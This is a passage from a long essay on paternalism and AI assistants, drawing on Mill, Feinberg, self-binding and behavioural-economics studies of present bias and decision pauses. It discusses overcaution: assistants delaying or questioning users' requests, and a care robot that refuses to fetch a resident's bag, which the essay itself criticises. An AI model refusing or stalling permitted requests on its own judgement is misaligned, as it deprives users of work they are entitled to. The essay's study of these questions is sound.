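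Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, replies with an example. Amy gives her colleague Sam a book for his birthday, purely because he will enjoy it. She has nothing to apologise for, although Sam never authorised her to act for his good. But if Sam has said he dislikes reading and doesn't want a book, and Amy gives him one anyway in the hope of converting him, Sheintul thinks she does wrong. The problem is not her kind motive but that she takes over a decision that belongs to Sam. By this reasoning, an assistant may mention a fee unasked, but it would wrong the user by mentioning fees again after being told "stop telling me about fees".

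In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, Cornell argues that paternalism is wrong because it expresses the view that the other person can't make good judgements for themselves. He thinks it is wrong in the way an insult is, and that a measure's coerciveness is a poor guide to how objectionable it is. He quotes an example from Peter de Marneffe, in which a government offers gay and lesbian people free psychotherapy to change their orientation, so that they may lead happier lives. The offer takes away nobody's choices, but it is easy to see why the people it is meant to help would object.

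If Cornell is right, the wording of a confirmation step matters more than the few seconds it takes. A bank that holds every first payment to a new account for a day obstructs people more than an assistant that asks "Are you sure you're thinking clearly?", but the assistant's question is more insulting. The question is worse still if the user finds out that the assistant never asks their husband the same thing.

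### The unsafe bridge

Many later discussions go back to an example in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn them. Mill thought that an official or anyone else could seize the person and turn them back without really infringing their liberty. Liberty consists in doing what one desires, he wrote, and this person doesn't desire to fall into the river.

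Mill limited this permission severely. When harm is possible but not certain, he thought that only the traveller can judge whether the reason for crossing is good enough, and that others should warn them and then let them go. He made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from thinking properly.

An assistant hardly ever faces Mill's emergency, in which there is no time to warn the person. It is already talking to the user, and the bookings will stay in place until it acts, so it can nearly always mention the $400 first. Mill's exception for excitement might allow an assistant to do slightly more than warn a user who is beside themselves. But anger alone shouldn't be enough, because plenty of people can be furious and still think about money.

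Mill's remarks on selling poisons apply more closely to a confirmation step. He approved of warning labels, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the product is dangerous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, which would make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He suggested instead that sellers keep a register and ask each buyer what the poison was for. He compared this to the signatures and witnesses the law requires for a contract, which provide evidence that the agreement was real if it is later disputed. His register was meant to catch poisoners, so it wasn't paternalistic. A recorded "yes, cancel it, I know about the fee" could similarly help both sides if the user later denied agreeing to the charge.

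### Voluntary enough

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) develops Mill's exceptions into a general standard. Feinberg distinguishes hard paternalists, who think interference can be right even when a choice is fully voluntary, from soft paternalists, who think it is right only when the choice isn't voluntary enough or when someone needs to find out whether it is. He defends soft paternalism but doubts that it is really paternalism, because it aims to give effect to the person's own choice.

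In one of Feinberg's examples, which is similar to the trip, a drunk and badly informed man agrees to a proposal that is very dangerous for him. Feinberg would let the law delay the deal until it is clear what the man really wants. If the man agrees again the next morning, sober and knowing all the facts, the soft paternalist no longer has a reason to stop him, however bad the deal is.

How voluntary a choice must be before others should leave it alone depends on the harm it could cause. If a man spreads cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, a friend might mention it but should not stop him. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, the friend must step in and find out whether he knows what it is. Feinberg raises the standard as the possible harm becomes more serious and more likely, so a 50% chance of serious injury calls for more certainty than a 20% chance. He also raises it when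 the harm cannot be undone, because nobody can then correct a mistake about what the person meant.

He doesn't raise the standard just because a choice looks foolish, since that would indirectly bring in the observer's values. Ignorance of a safer way to get the same thing is different, because a person who doesn't know about the alternative hasn't really rejected it. If the airline would move the flight to another month for free, an assistant should say so. If the user still prefers to cancel, the assistant should do it.

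People so rarely choose some acts voluntarily that we may also suspect anyone attempting one of not acting voluntarily. Feinberg thinks that anyone who sees a man about to chop off his own hand may presume that he doesn't really want to, and stop him by force. But the man must be able to rebut that presumption. Statistics about people in general can justify asking someone whether he means to do something, but his answer then counts for more.

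Feinberg was writing mainly about the law, and his examples often involve using force on someone. But a user asks an assistant to carry out the act itself. A passer-by has to restrain the man with the axe, while someone he asks to swing it only has to pause. A short check is therefore easier to justify for an assistant than for a police officer.

Applied to the trip, the standard gives different answers as the stakes change:

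| What the user asks the assistant to cancel | What Feinberg's standard suggests |
| --- | --- |
| A restaurant table that anyone can rebook for nothing | Cancel it |
| A fare, with $400 forfeited | State the fee and act on a clear yes, even an angry one |
| A $9,000 family holiday with no refund, when waiting until noon costs nothing | Explain this and hold off until the morning |
| The same holiday, when the user repeats the request calmly at breakfast | Cancel it |

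In the $400 case, the request is less voluntary because the user is angry and may not know about the fee. The assistant can tell them about the fee in one sentence. If the user then says yes, they are still somewhat angry, but for most people losing $400 isn't grave enough to justify waiting for a calmer answer. If the user's last $400 is for next week's rent, the request would need to be more clearly voluntary before the assistant acts on it. The table assumes that waiting won't raise the fee.

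Feinberg sets a higher standard for heroin, because someone can know that it is addictive and still have only a dim sense of what addiction is like. He suggests that having them talk to advanced addicts before they decide might help. For a lost fare, the same reasoning would lead to the dream-house pictures and alarms that Engström imagined for Alice. It makes sense to limit vivid warnings to very serious and permanent harms, since vivid warnings about smaller harms are likely to become pressure.

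In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson questions the idea that a poorly considered choice doesn't really belong to the person who makes it. Feinberg calls nonvoluntary choices "the genuine choices of no one at all", which Arneson thinks is an exaggeration. A person's settled values can include a liking for impetuous decisions. A user who has always booked and cancelled trips on a whim, and likes living that way, is acting in character when they ask an assistant to do so at one in the morning.

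Arneson also explains why a soft paternalist can't appeal to later gratitude. Suppose young people choose to smoke because it suits their image of themselves, knowing that older smokers tend to regret having started. If they choose voluntarily enough, Feinberg's principles give no ground for stopping them on behalf of their older selves. Likewise, "you'll thank me in the morning" doesn't justify keeping the trip. Justification depends on how well the user can choose now, and likely regret is at most a reason to check.

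### Nudges, bans and the problem of knowledge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the name libertarian paternalism to their approach of helping people choose better without taking any options away. Its main tool is the nudge, a change in how a choice is set up that predictably affects what people do but forbids nothing and is easy to avoid. For example, a cafeteria can put fruit at eye level, and an employer can enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein point out that some influence is unavoidable, because the cafeteria has to put the food somewhere.

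An assistant can't avoid influencing the user's choice. If the user would get a partial refund for cancelling a $1,500 trip, "you'll lose $400" and "you'll get $1,100 back" describe the same outcome but may affect the decision differently. Dworkin discusses a well-known finding that people are more likely to accept an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. An assistant could give both figures, but it would still have to decide what happens if the user falls asleep without answering. Leaving the trip booked relies on people's tendency to stick with whatever is already in place, as many nudges do.

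A common objection to nudges is that people often don't notice them and so can't resist them. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default influenced people just as much after they learned it had been chosen for that purpose. If this holds elsewhere, an assistant has little reason to hide its nudges. It can state the default openly, as in "I'll leave it booked unless you tell me to cancel", and the user can overrule it.

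Sarah Conly thinks nudges are too weak. She defends hard paternalism, such as a ban on cigarettes, because she thinks people reason badly in predictable ways and that leaving them to suffer the consequences does not show them much respect. But the interference she defends is meant to help people reach their own long-term goals, and she wants evidence that a measure works and does more good than harm. Legislators can draw on decades of research about cigarettes, while an assistant handling a request about one quarrel has only a six-word message and perhaps some old emails to go on. Even someone who accepts Conly's argument could therefore doubt that it justifies overruling the user.

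Arneson allows hard paternalism in a narrower set of cases. A law that requires seat belts restricts people far less than one that dictates how they must worship. If an interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous, he thinks it would be fanatical to insist on the right to be left alone. This might support delaying an irreversible transfer of someone's life savings by an hour, even after they have clearly said yes, but it wouldn't support much interference when only $400 is at stake.

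Other critics question whether anyone can know what a person truly prefers. Judith Lichtenberg's *Paternalism, Manipulation, Freedom, and the Good* points out that people have conflicting wants, such as a comfortable retirement and more income now. Robert Sugden doubts that each person has a hidden rational self with settled preferences, or that most people are asking for help resisting their own desires. For example, someone who says "I really should eat less cake" hasn't asked anyone to put the cake out of reach. Sugden thinks people can value the opportunity to act on whatever they turn out to want, and can take responsibility for the results.

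The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman add that a planner would need to know how strong each person's bias is and how far that person already corrects for it. A user who knows they cancel things when angry may pay extra for refundable tickets. An assistant that also makes them wait is correcting a problem they have already dealt with.

Rizzo and Whitman also worry about where the interference would stop. Many small steps lead from a reminder to a ban, and someone who has accepted one will find it hard to say why the next is unacceptable. An assistant might begin by asking about $400 fees, then ask about a $40 takeaway, and then hold back late-night messages to a former partner. Feinberg's sliding standard raises the same worry, because someone has to decide how far it slides. A firm rule would help if it required the assistant to accept a clear and informed yes in all but the gravest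 cases, whatever its own theory of the user.

### Tied to the mast

Many of these objections lose their force when the user has asked for the resistance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he signals to them to free him, and they add more rope. This is self-binding, which means arranging in advance for one's later wishes to be resisted.

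The crew aren't treating Ulysses paternalistically in any troubling sense, because they are carrying out his judgement. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between an AI system that people authorise to help them act on their higher-order goals and one that sets or enforces those goals for them. They add that some people may prefer an assistant that simply follows instructions, and should be able to have one.

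Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman is a harder case. The nobleman, a young socialist, expects to inherit vast estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age, he asks her to consent. Parfit thought she might feel unable to break her promise, since she made it to the young man and the middle-aged one can't release her from it.

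Both men gave a considered order and later contradicted it, but the crew have a much easier decision than the wife. Ulysses predicted exactly when and why he would change his mind, and he was soon glad the crew had ignored him. The nobleman's later wish is more settled. He may have thought about it for years, and he may never return to his old view. If his wife keeps her promise, she sides with his younger self, who in a sense no longer exists, against the man she lives with.

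Arneson explains that on Feinberg's view of personal sovereignty, a person's past voluntary choice may rightly restrict the choices they can make now. Mill accepted that people should generally keep their agreements with one another, but he made an exception for contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. A person who does that gives up all later use of their freedom, and Mill denied that the principle of freedom could require that someone "should be free not to be free".

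Telling an assistant "don't book the casino hotel after ten at night, whatever I say" is like the order Ulysses gave. It is specific, it covers a few hours, and the user can change it the next morning. "Never let me lend my brother money again" starts out similar, but after six years and a reconciliation it looks more like the nobleman's. An assistant could reasonably enforce the first order and treat the second as a reason to check with the user. It could also let users cancel any such order after a cooling-off period, so that they can't undo it on impulse but aren't bound by it for life.

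Even when an order applies only for a short time, circumstances can change in ways the person didn't foresee. Alice's user may have had a meeting moved, and the woman who asks for an epidural after all may also be responding to something she didn't expect. Ulysses, by contrast, learned nothing from the Sirens that was relevant to whether he should drown. So an assistant that has agreed to resist someone should still ask what has changed and take a real answer seriously.

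### A bag from the other room

Robots in care homes raise the same questions for people who may have no other way to get what they want. In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) imagine a resident called Mohammed, who has depression and lung problems and misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The bag may contain cigarettes, so the robot offers him gum that is nearby. When he insists on the bag, the robot infers that he wants to smoke, declines, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

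The idea of "intelligent disobedience" comes from guide dogs, which learn to ignore commands that would lead their handlers into danger. In the proposal, the robot has some fixed aims, such as protecting residents' health. It works out what the person wants and how they plan to get it, checks whether the plan conflicts with those aims, and looks for a response that resolves any conflict. Paster and colleagues admit that this approach assumes Mohammed shares the robot's aim of protecting his health, when he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his, and that the bag might just contain a phone.

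A guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into the path of a car is much like someone turning a person back from Mill's bridge, because the handler wants to cross safely and can't see the car. Mohammed probably knows that smoking is bad for his lungs, and he has asked twice, so there is little sign of haste. His depression might be a reason to check on him, but a single cigarette is a small risk by Feinberg's standard. The home's ban, which may exist partly for other residents' comfort, is a separate reason for the robot not to help him smoke indoors, but it doesn't justify keeping his own bag from him. The robot could bring the bag and remind him of the rule. If Mohammed can't walk to the next room, refusing to bring it is more like hiding Fatima's keys than declining to lend her a car.

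The Open Roboethics initiative polled the public on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, and the answers depended on who owned the robot. People who answer online polls about robots may not think like care-home residents, and their answers may also reflect their views on drinking. Dworkin describes experiments in which people on the left and right accepted or rejected the same kind of nudge depending on whose politics it served.

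Ownership matters to some extent, as it did with Rob's car. A hospital that owns a robot can decide that the robot won't carry alcohol, just as it can decide not to sell any. But ownership doesn't settle who should decide whether someone drinks. If a daughter buys a robot for her father's flat and tells it to refuse him whisky, she has paid for the robot, but he lives there and would be the one drinking the whisky.

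## How often do impulsive choices differ from what people want later?

Whether an assistant should question hasty requests depends a good deal on the endorsement probability, q, the chance that the user would still want the request carried out after thinking it over. Questioning will mostly annoy users if they nearly always stand by their hasty requests, but it looks more worthwhile if they go back on half of them. Economists and psychologists have long studied something close to this, namely how often people plan one thing and then choose another when the moment comes.

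### $100 today or $120 next week

Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever is available now, so that people reverse their plans when the moment comes. Economists often describe it with the beta-delta model, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here U is how attractive an option looks today, u₀ is the satisfaction it brings now, u₁ is the satisfaction one period later, and so on. Delta (δ) measures ordinary impatience. If it is 0.99 a week, each extra week of waiting takes 1% off the value. Beta (β) applies once, to all future satisfaction. A beta of 1 means no present bias, and a lower beta means the person gives the future less weight relative to the present.

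Suppose someone has a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1, and gets one unit of satisfaction from each dollar. They can have $100 today or $120 next week. Today's $100 counts in full, while next week's $120 counts as 0.7 × 120 = 84, so they take the $100. Had they chosen a week earlier, both sums would have been in the future and beta would have reduced both.

| When the person chooses | $100 is worth | $120 is worth | They choose |
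| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A week before the $100 is due | 70 | 84 | $120 |
| On the day the $100 is due | 100 | 84 | $100 |

The sums and dates are the same in both rows. Delta alone could not produce this switch, because each week of delay would shrink both amounts by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged.

The model also applies to choices between two things available at the same time. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, compare a "virtue", which brings 25 units of satisfaction at once and 200 later, with a "vice", which brings 100 at once and 100 later. With a beta of 0.5, which halves future satisfaction, someone choosing for right now prefers the vice, by 150 to 125. If they choose one period ahead, all the satisfaction is in the future and is halved, so they prefer the virtue, by 112.5 to 100.

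### Fruit next week, a Mars bar now

Read and van Leeuwen tested this on 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The researchers offered each person a free snack and asked them to choose it for a set time the following week. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were Mars bars, Snickers, crisps and nuts. A week later, the researchers came back and asked each person again what they wanted. Many felt they should take their first choice, but the researchers told them they could have anything.

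Of the 200 participants, 99 had picked fruit for the following week. Roughly 70 of those 99 took an unhealthy snack once it was in front of them. Of the 101 who had picked an unhealthy snack in advance, only about five switched to fruit. If people had been choosing at random, far more should have switched to fruit.

Still, even with free chocolate on offer, about 125 of the 200 chose the kind of snack they had planned, although many of them had planned on chocolate from the start.

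### Hungry, angry or craving

People also choose differently in a hot state, a temporary condition such as anger, hunger or craving that changes what they want. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, argued that a strong hot state crowds out nearly every goal except relieving it. He added that people who aren't in such a state underestimate its influence when they predict or remember their own behaviour or judge someone else's. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap.

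The snack study partly tested this idea. The researchers approached some people just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and they varied the delivery time in the same way. Among people who would get their snack after lunch, when they would not be hungry, 44% of those who chose while hungry picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who chose while full.

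People who had just eaten made the opposite mistake. When the snack was due in the late afternoon, just over half of them picked something unhealthy, compared with 78% of people who were already hungry. They knew what time the snack would come but seem to have underestimated how hungry they would be. A calm person can therefore also misjudge what they will want later.

Jarrett (2007), in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*, describes a small experiment by Loewenstein and others in which craving had a similar effect. Thirteen people in treatment for heroin addiction made real choices between cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, that they would receive five days later. They typically valued the extra dose at $35 if they had just had a dose, and at $60 if they were about to have one and were craving it. When they could have the extra dose immediately,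 the figure rose to $75.

Loewenstein thought these effects were fairly narrow. He thought a hungry person becomes short-sighted about food but would probably choose between money now and money later much as usual. If he is right, an assistant has no special reason to doubt an angry user's order for printer ink, though it might doubt a message to the person they are angry with. But these effects may be broader than he thought. Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you’re hungry* describes an experiment in which some participants fasted for ten hours, and their hunger also affected decisions unrelated to food.

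The strength of the feeling also matters. Loewenstein thought people handle mild states quite sensibly, such as by going home early when they are a little sleepy. He also observed that salespeople who stir up strong feelings tend to insist on an immediate decision, presumably because they know the feelings will fade. The user who cancels a trip after a quarrel may be in much the same position as these salespeople's customers, though without anyone rushing the decision.

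### Paying to be locked out

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a much longer experiment on social media. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override a limit on the spot.

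Setting limits was optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks. People have little reason to pay for a restriction unless they expect to be tempted later to do something they would now rather not do.

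The researchers also used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spent on these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is higher than the measured 16% mainly because the model includes habit formation, where using an app more today makes people want it more tomorrow.

Participants varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the experiment, put the effect of self-control problems at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones. An assistant that treated every late-night request for another video as a lapse would be wrong about many of these people.

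People left alone with the same feature would probably have cut back less than the participants did. The participants had volunteered through online advertisements at the start of the pandemic, and they set limits, with guidance from the surveys, to match the use they called ideal. Although the limits helped people stick more closely to their plans, they had no statistically significant effect on overall well-being within those few weeks.

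### When the plan is the mistake

Plans can also serve people badly, though the ones in these examples seem sensible because fruit is healthy and most people think they look at their phones too much. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went to the gym an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. The difference came to about $600 over a whole membership.

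Members expected to go 9.5 times a month but went 4.17 times. At 9.5 visits, even the standard $85 fee would have been under $9 a visit, so the contract was a reasonable choice given how often they expected to go. The mistake that cost them money was overestimating their visits when they signed up.

DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency, though they accept that pressure from sales staff could explain most of what they found. Some members may also have chosen a flat fee so that the cost of a visit could never be an excuse to stay at home. That wouldn't explain why members expected to go more than twice as often as they did, or why an average of 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract.

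A user who tells an assistant "sign me up for the monthly plan, I'm going three times a week from now on" sounds more considered than one who writes "ugh, just cancel the gym". But cancelling may save the second user $70 a month. Reminding the first user that they went four times last month might help, but asking about their mood would not.

### Borrowers who see it coming

People can also know that they will give in. Payday loans are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. A typical one costs $15 for every $100 borrowed over two weeks, an annual rate of 391%. Critics say these loans trap people who never expected to borrow again.

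Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, asked 1,205 customers of a payday lender in Indiana how likely they were to take out another payday loan within eight weeks. The average answer was 70%, and 74% of those left to borrow as usual did so. Borrowers therefore underestimated by four percentage points, while the 103 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted, on average, that they would underestimate by 30.

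Experience seems to explain much of this accuracy. The least experienced quarter, who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 points. People also predicted badly in unfamiliar situations. The researchers offered some borrowers $100 to stay free of payday debt for eight weeks. According to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*, the average borrower thought this offer would cut their chance of borrowing again to 50%, but 70% of those who received it borrowed again.

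These borrowers did have present bias. The researchers estimated their average beta at between 0.74 and 0.83, close to the 0.7 in the $100 example. They wanted to borrow less, though most of them knew they probably wouldn't. More than half said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and on average they valued the $100 offer 30% more than people without present bias would have.

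If an assistant warns an experienced borrower "you may end up needing another loan," the borrower already knows this better than the assistant does. A first-time borrower might be surprised to need another. Designers who assume that an assistant's users don't understand their own habits could make the same mistake the experts did.

### Impatience without haste

Beta and delta describe how much weight a person gives to the future, not how much thought went into a choice. Researchers often treat a preference for smaller, earlier rewards as a measure of impulsivity, but van Baal, Walasek and colleagues argue against this in *Impulsivity and self-control as timeless concepts*. They view impulsivity as a lack of reflection, which makes it closely related to offhand requests.

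In one hypothetical example, Charlie is an accountant who is moving to a new city in October. In June she agrees to buy a colleague's house for $1 million and move in that December. He offers to let her have it in October for another $25,000, but she declines. In September she reconsiders. If she waits, she will have to find temporary housing and move twice while starting a new job, so she decides to pay the $25,000.

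Charlie reversed her plan and paid a good deal to get something sooner. She thought hard about this second choice, and if either choice was hasty, it was the first one, in June. A researcher who saw only the two choices might still group her with the people who swapped an apple for a Mars bar.

Someone could object that this isn't present bias, because the term usually covers changes of mind that come without new information. Charlie may have learned something over the summer, or she may only have started to take seriously what she already knew. Even a friend who had heard the whole story would find it hard to tell which, and an assistant that saw only the two instructions would have no way to tell.

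People can also make hasty choices that favour the future. Van Baal and colleagues describe an employee choosing how much of their salary to pay into a pension. The highest rate is the suggested option on the form, and the employee accepts it without thinking about their budget. A test that equated prudence with waiting for later rewards would count this offhand choice as careful.

In a study that van Baal and colleagues cite, 1,676 people completed ten behavioural tasks and ten questionnaires about impulsivity. Their choices between money now and money later had a correlation of less than 0.11 with the general impulsivity shared by the other measures, where 1 would be a perfect match. A user's preference for $80 today over $100 next month is therefore a very weak guide to whether they think before they type.

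Aristotle distinguished two ways of acting against one's better judgement. Some people deliberate and reach a decision but then give in to passion, while others act on passion before they deliberate. An assistant adds little by repeating the arguments against an action to a user who already knows them from deliberating, but for a user who hasn't deliberated, a single fact could be the first argument they have considered.

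### Which choice was the mistake?

When someone plans to eat an apple and then takes a Mars bar, there are at least four possible explanations. They may have given in to temptation, or been hungrier than they predicted when they made the plan. They may have picked the apple partly because a stranger was asking and it seemed the respectable answer. Or they may not have cared much either way. The recorded choices are the same in all four cases, but taking the Mars bar is a mistake only in the first.

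Economists judging which regulations would help people usually take the earlier preference as the standard. The payday researchers do too, and they describe the practice as common but "somewhat controversial". The argument for it is that someone choosing a week ahead isn't tempted by having either option at hand, so they may see the trade-off more clearly.

On the other hand, a person choosing for next week doesn't have to resist anything yet. Read and van Leeuwen make this point about participants who were hungry both when they planned their snack and when they made the final choice. They already knew how it felt to want a snack in the late afternoon, yet most of the few who planned on fruit still switched. The researchers compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, expecting to have self-control later that they won't exercise now. It isn't obvious that such a plan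 deserves more respect than the person's later choice.

The same difficulty is more serious for the people in treatment for heroin addiction. When they were satisfied, they valued the later dose at $35, even though they would be craving it by the time they received it. That figure underestimated how much they would want the dose, but it might still be the better estimate of how much they ought to want it. Calling one number the true preference doesn't settle whether an assistant should care about what people will want or what they ought to want.

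Steps people take to restrain themselves are better evidence of what they want on reflection than a reversal alone. The phone users who set limits, kept them for weeks and gave up money for them were trying to restrain their later wishes. The snack eaters took no such steps. If a user has blocked a casino's website and then asks the assistant to find a way round the block, the assistant has some grounds for thinking that the earlier decision still matters to them. It has much weaker grounds if the user only said last week that they might eat more fruit.

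### The trouble with regret

Regret depends on things other than the quality of the decision, so asking people afterwards whether they regret a choice doesn't by itself settle whether it was a mistake. A user who wakes up sorry about a cancelled trip may still have been right to cancel it.

How people judge a past choice depends partly on their state when they look back. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* presents experiments in which people explained their own or someone else's past behaviour. Tired people attributed it mainly to states such as tiredness, while rested people underestimated such influences and looked for other reasons. So a user who has slept well may read last night's message and conclude that they were being petty, or that they secretly wanted to stay at home, when they were mostly just exhausted. If the assistant asked again the next night, when the user was tired, it might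 get a different answer.

A user who is still furious at breakfast may also be delighted that the trip is off, and only change their mind on Friday.

Regret also depends on how a decision turns out, as it did for the holidaymaker who was unhappy with a careful decision after a week of rain. Good luck can likewise make a hasty decision look wise. If two people cancel the same trip in anger and a storm then closes one traveller's airport, that person is glad to have cancelled, while the other regrets missing a week of sunshine with friends. An assistant that learned from their regret would conclude that only one of them had chosen well, even though both made the same choice in the same state of mind.

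Even the traveller who is sorry might have regretted going more, as the ethicist in the fictional company meeting would point out.

Regret is still some evidence, especially when it recurs. If a user has cancelled and rebooked three trips after three quarrels, one storm can't explain the pattern. It also helps to ask users the morning after a quarrel whether they would still send the message, before they see the beach photographs and know how the choice turned out.

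### From snacks to instructions

None of these experiments measured the endorsement probability of an instruction to an assistant, and their percentages would be poor substitutes for it. Researchers choose snacks, loans and social media because they expect people to waver over them. Social media companies may also have made the wavering worse. Allcott and colleagues report that a March 2026 decision, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Nobody has tried as hard to make people want their heating turned down. About 38% of the Amsterdam employees changed to a different kind of snack, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how many users would take back a request to move a meeting.

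The direction of the findings probably generalizes better than the numbers. Reversals are most likely when a choice brings immediate pleasure or relief but has later drawbacks, and when the person is in a hot state that is relevant to the choice. Cancelling a trip after a quarrel fits quite well, because the relief is immediate, the loss of the holiday is weeks away, and Loewenstein says that anger increases people's taste for aggressive actions. But his account of anger is mostly theoretical, and the figures here come from hunger and craving, so applying them to an angry message is an extrapolation.

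Under the beta-delta model, an assistant could also change which plans people keep, because it reduces the effort involved. Suppose booking a dental appointment takes 10 units of effort today and brings a benefit worth 12 later. For someone with a beta of 0.7, the benefit counts as 8.4, so they put it off. A week earlier, the effort would also have been discounted, to 7, so they would have planned to book. If an assistant cuts the effort to 1, they can say "oh fine, book the dentist" and follow through on that plan. A confirmation step would put some of the effort back.

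With temptations, though, saving people effort works against their plans. Someone who won't walk to the shop for ice cream at eleven at night may well ask an assistant to order it if asking is all they have to do. Having to walk had helped them keep to their plan, even if they never thought of it that way.

To measure q directly, researchers would need to take a large sample of ordinary requests and ask users a day later whether they would send them again. They would have to ask before users knew how things had turned out, so that luck didn't affect the answers, and at different times of day, so that a passing mood didn't skew them. The sample would also need to include requests that the assistant had delayed or declined, because users can regret those too.

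## Does a pause or a confirmation step improve choices?

An assistant that doubts a late-night request to cancel a trip can wait until morning, or at least ask the user to confirm. Whether that helps depends on how the user responds. An angry user may calm down, or think of something they had overlooked, such as the cancellation fee. But they may also find the question so tiresome that they drop the request, even though they still want the trip cancelled.

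Each of these would reduce cancellations, so counting cancellations can't show which one happened. A user who gives up out of irritation hasn't chosen any better, and even a real change of mind may not be an improvement. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2025) opens with a story about the philosopher Leibniz, who considered marrying when he was fifty. His prospective spouse wanted time to think, Leibniz used the time to think too, and he stayed single. It isn't clear from the story whether either of them was better off.

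### An hour with something to think about

The clearest evidence that a pause can prompt useful thought comes from an experiment in *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016). It paid 122 online workers $20 each to count the zeros in tables of ones and zeros, which took about a minute a table. The workers chose how to divide the tables between two one-hour sessions, and in most cases putting work off meant doing more of it. When delay added the most work, they could count 40 tables in the first session, 60 in the second, or a mixture of the two. Finishing the tables early didn't end the study any sooner.

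The researchers varied when people learned about these options and when they chose:

| Group | Learned the options | Chose | Average number of tables in the first session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No wait | At the start | Immediately, just before working | 30.4 |
| Informed wait | At the start | An hour later, just before working | 35.4 |
| Planning ahead | At the start | Immediately, an hour before working | 31.6 |
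| Uninformed wait | After an hour | Immediately, just before working | 29.1 |

People who knew the options and waited an hour before choosing put about 17% more work into the first session than people who chose at once, and so had less to do overall. Another group waited an hour without knowing the options and chose much like people who hadn't waited, so the delay by itself had no detectable benefit. Planning ahead produced only about a quarter of the gain, which suggests that present bias wasn't the main reason people put work off.

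Imas and colleagues repeated the comparison between no wait and an informed wait with 72 people in a laboratory, where staff banned phones and conversation. The wait increased early work by 14%. The researchers also gave participants unannounced trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and those who had waited did no better on them. The hour seems to have helped people with the choice they knew was coming, without making them more careful in general.

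However, the researchers inferred from the choices that participants had thought about the tables, and nobody observed them doing so. Online workers said they had spent their free time cooking, reading or watching television, but a few minutes' thought at some point in the hour might have been enough.

The third experiment took place at a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The researchers gave 258 customers a coupon for one bag of flour, with another bag added each day they kept it, up to five. When customers could redeem the coupon immediately, 25% took the single bag on the first possible day. When they had to wait a day, with the schedule also moved back a day, only 9% did. This result is harder to interpret because customers in the first group were already in the shop and may have doubted that the offer would still be there tomorrow.

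These findings favour telling the user about a cost before a pause rather than after it. If an assistant replies "I'll deal with that in the morning" and doesn't mention the fee until nine the next morning, the user spends the night knowing no more about it than the uninformed workers knew about their tables. If it mentions the fee at one, the user can think about it overnight. But the online workers were calm, so the experiment can't show whether people use the time as well when they are furious.

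### Six seconds before Instagram

An app called one sec adds a much shorter pause when users try to open a social media app that they have chosen to restrict. It also shows a message about what they are doing and gives them the option not to continue. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 users for six weeks. The users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open a restricted app. By the sixth week, they were also making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. The two effects together cut actual openings by 57%.

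To find out which part of the app was responsible, the researchers tested its features separately in an online experiment in which 500 people chose whether to watch viral video clips. The option to dismiss the clip reduced viewing the most. The short delay also reduced viewing, but the message encouraging people to deliberate did not.

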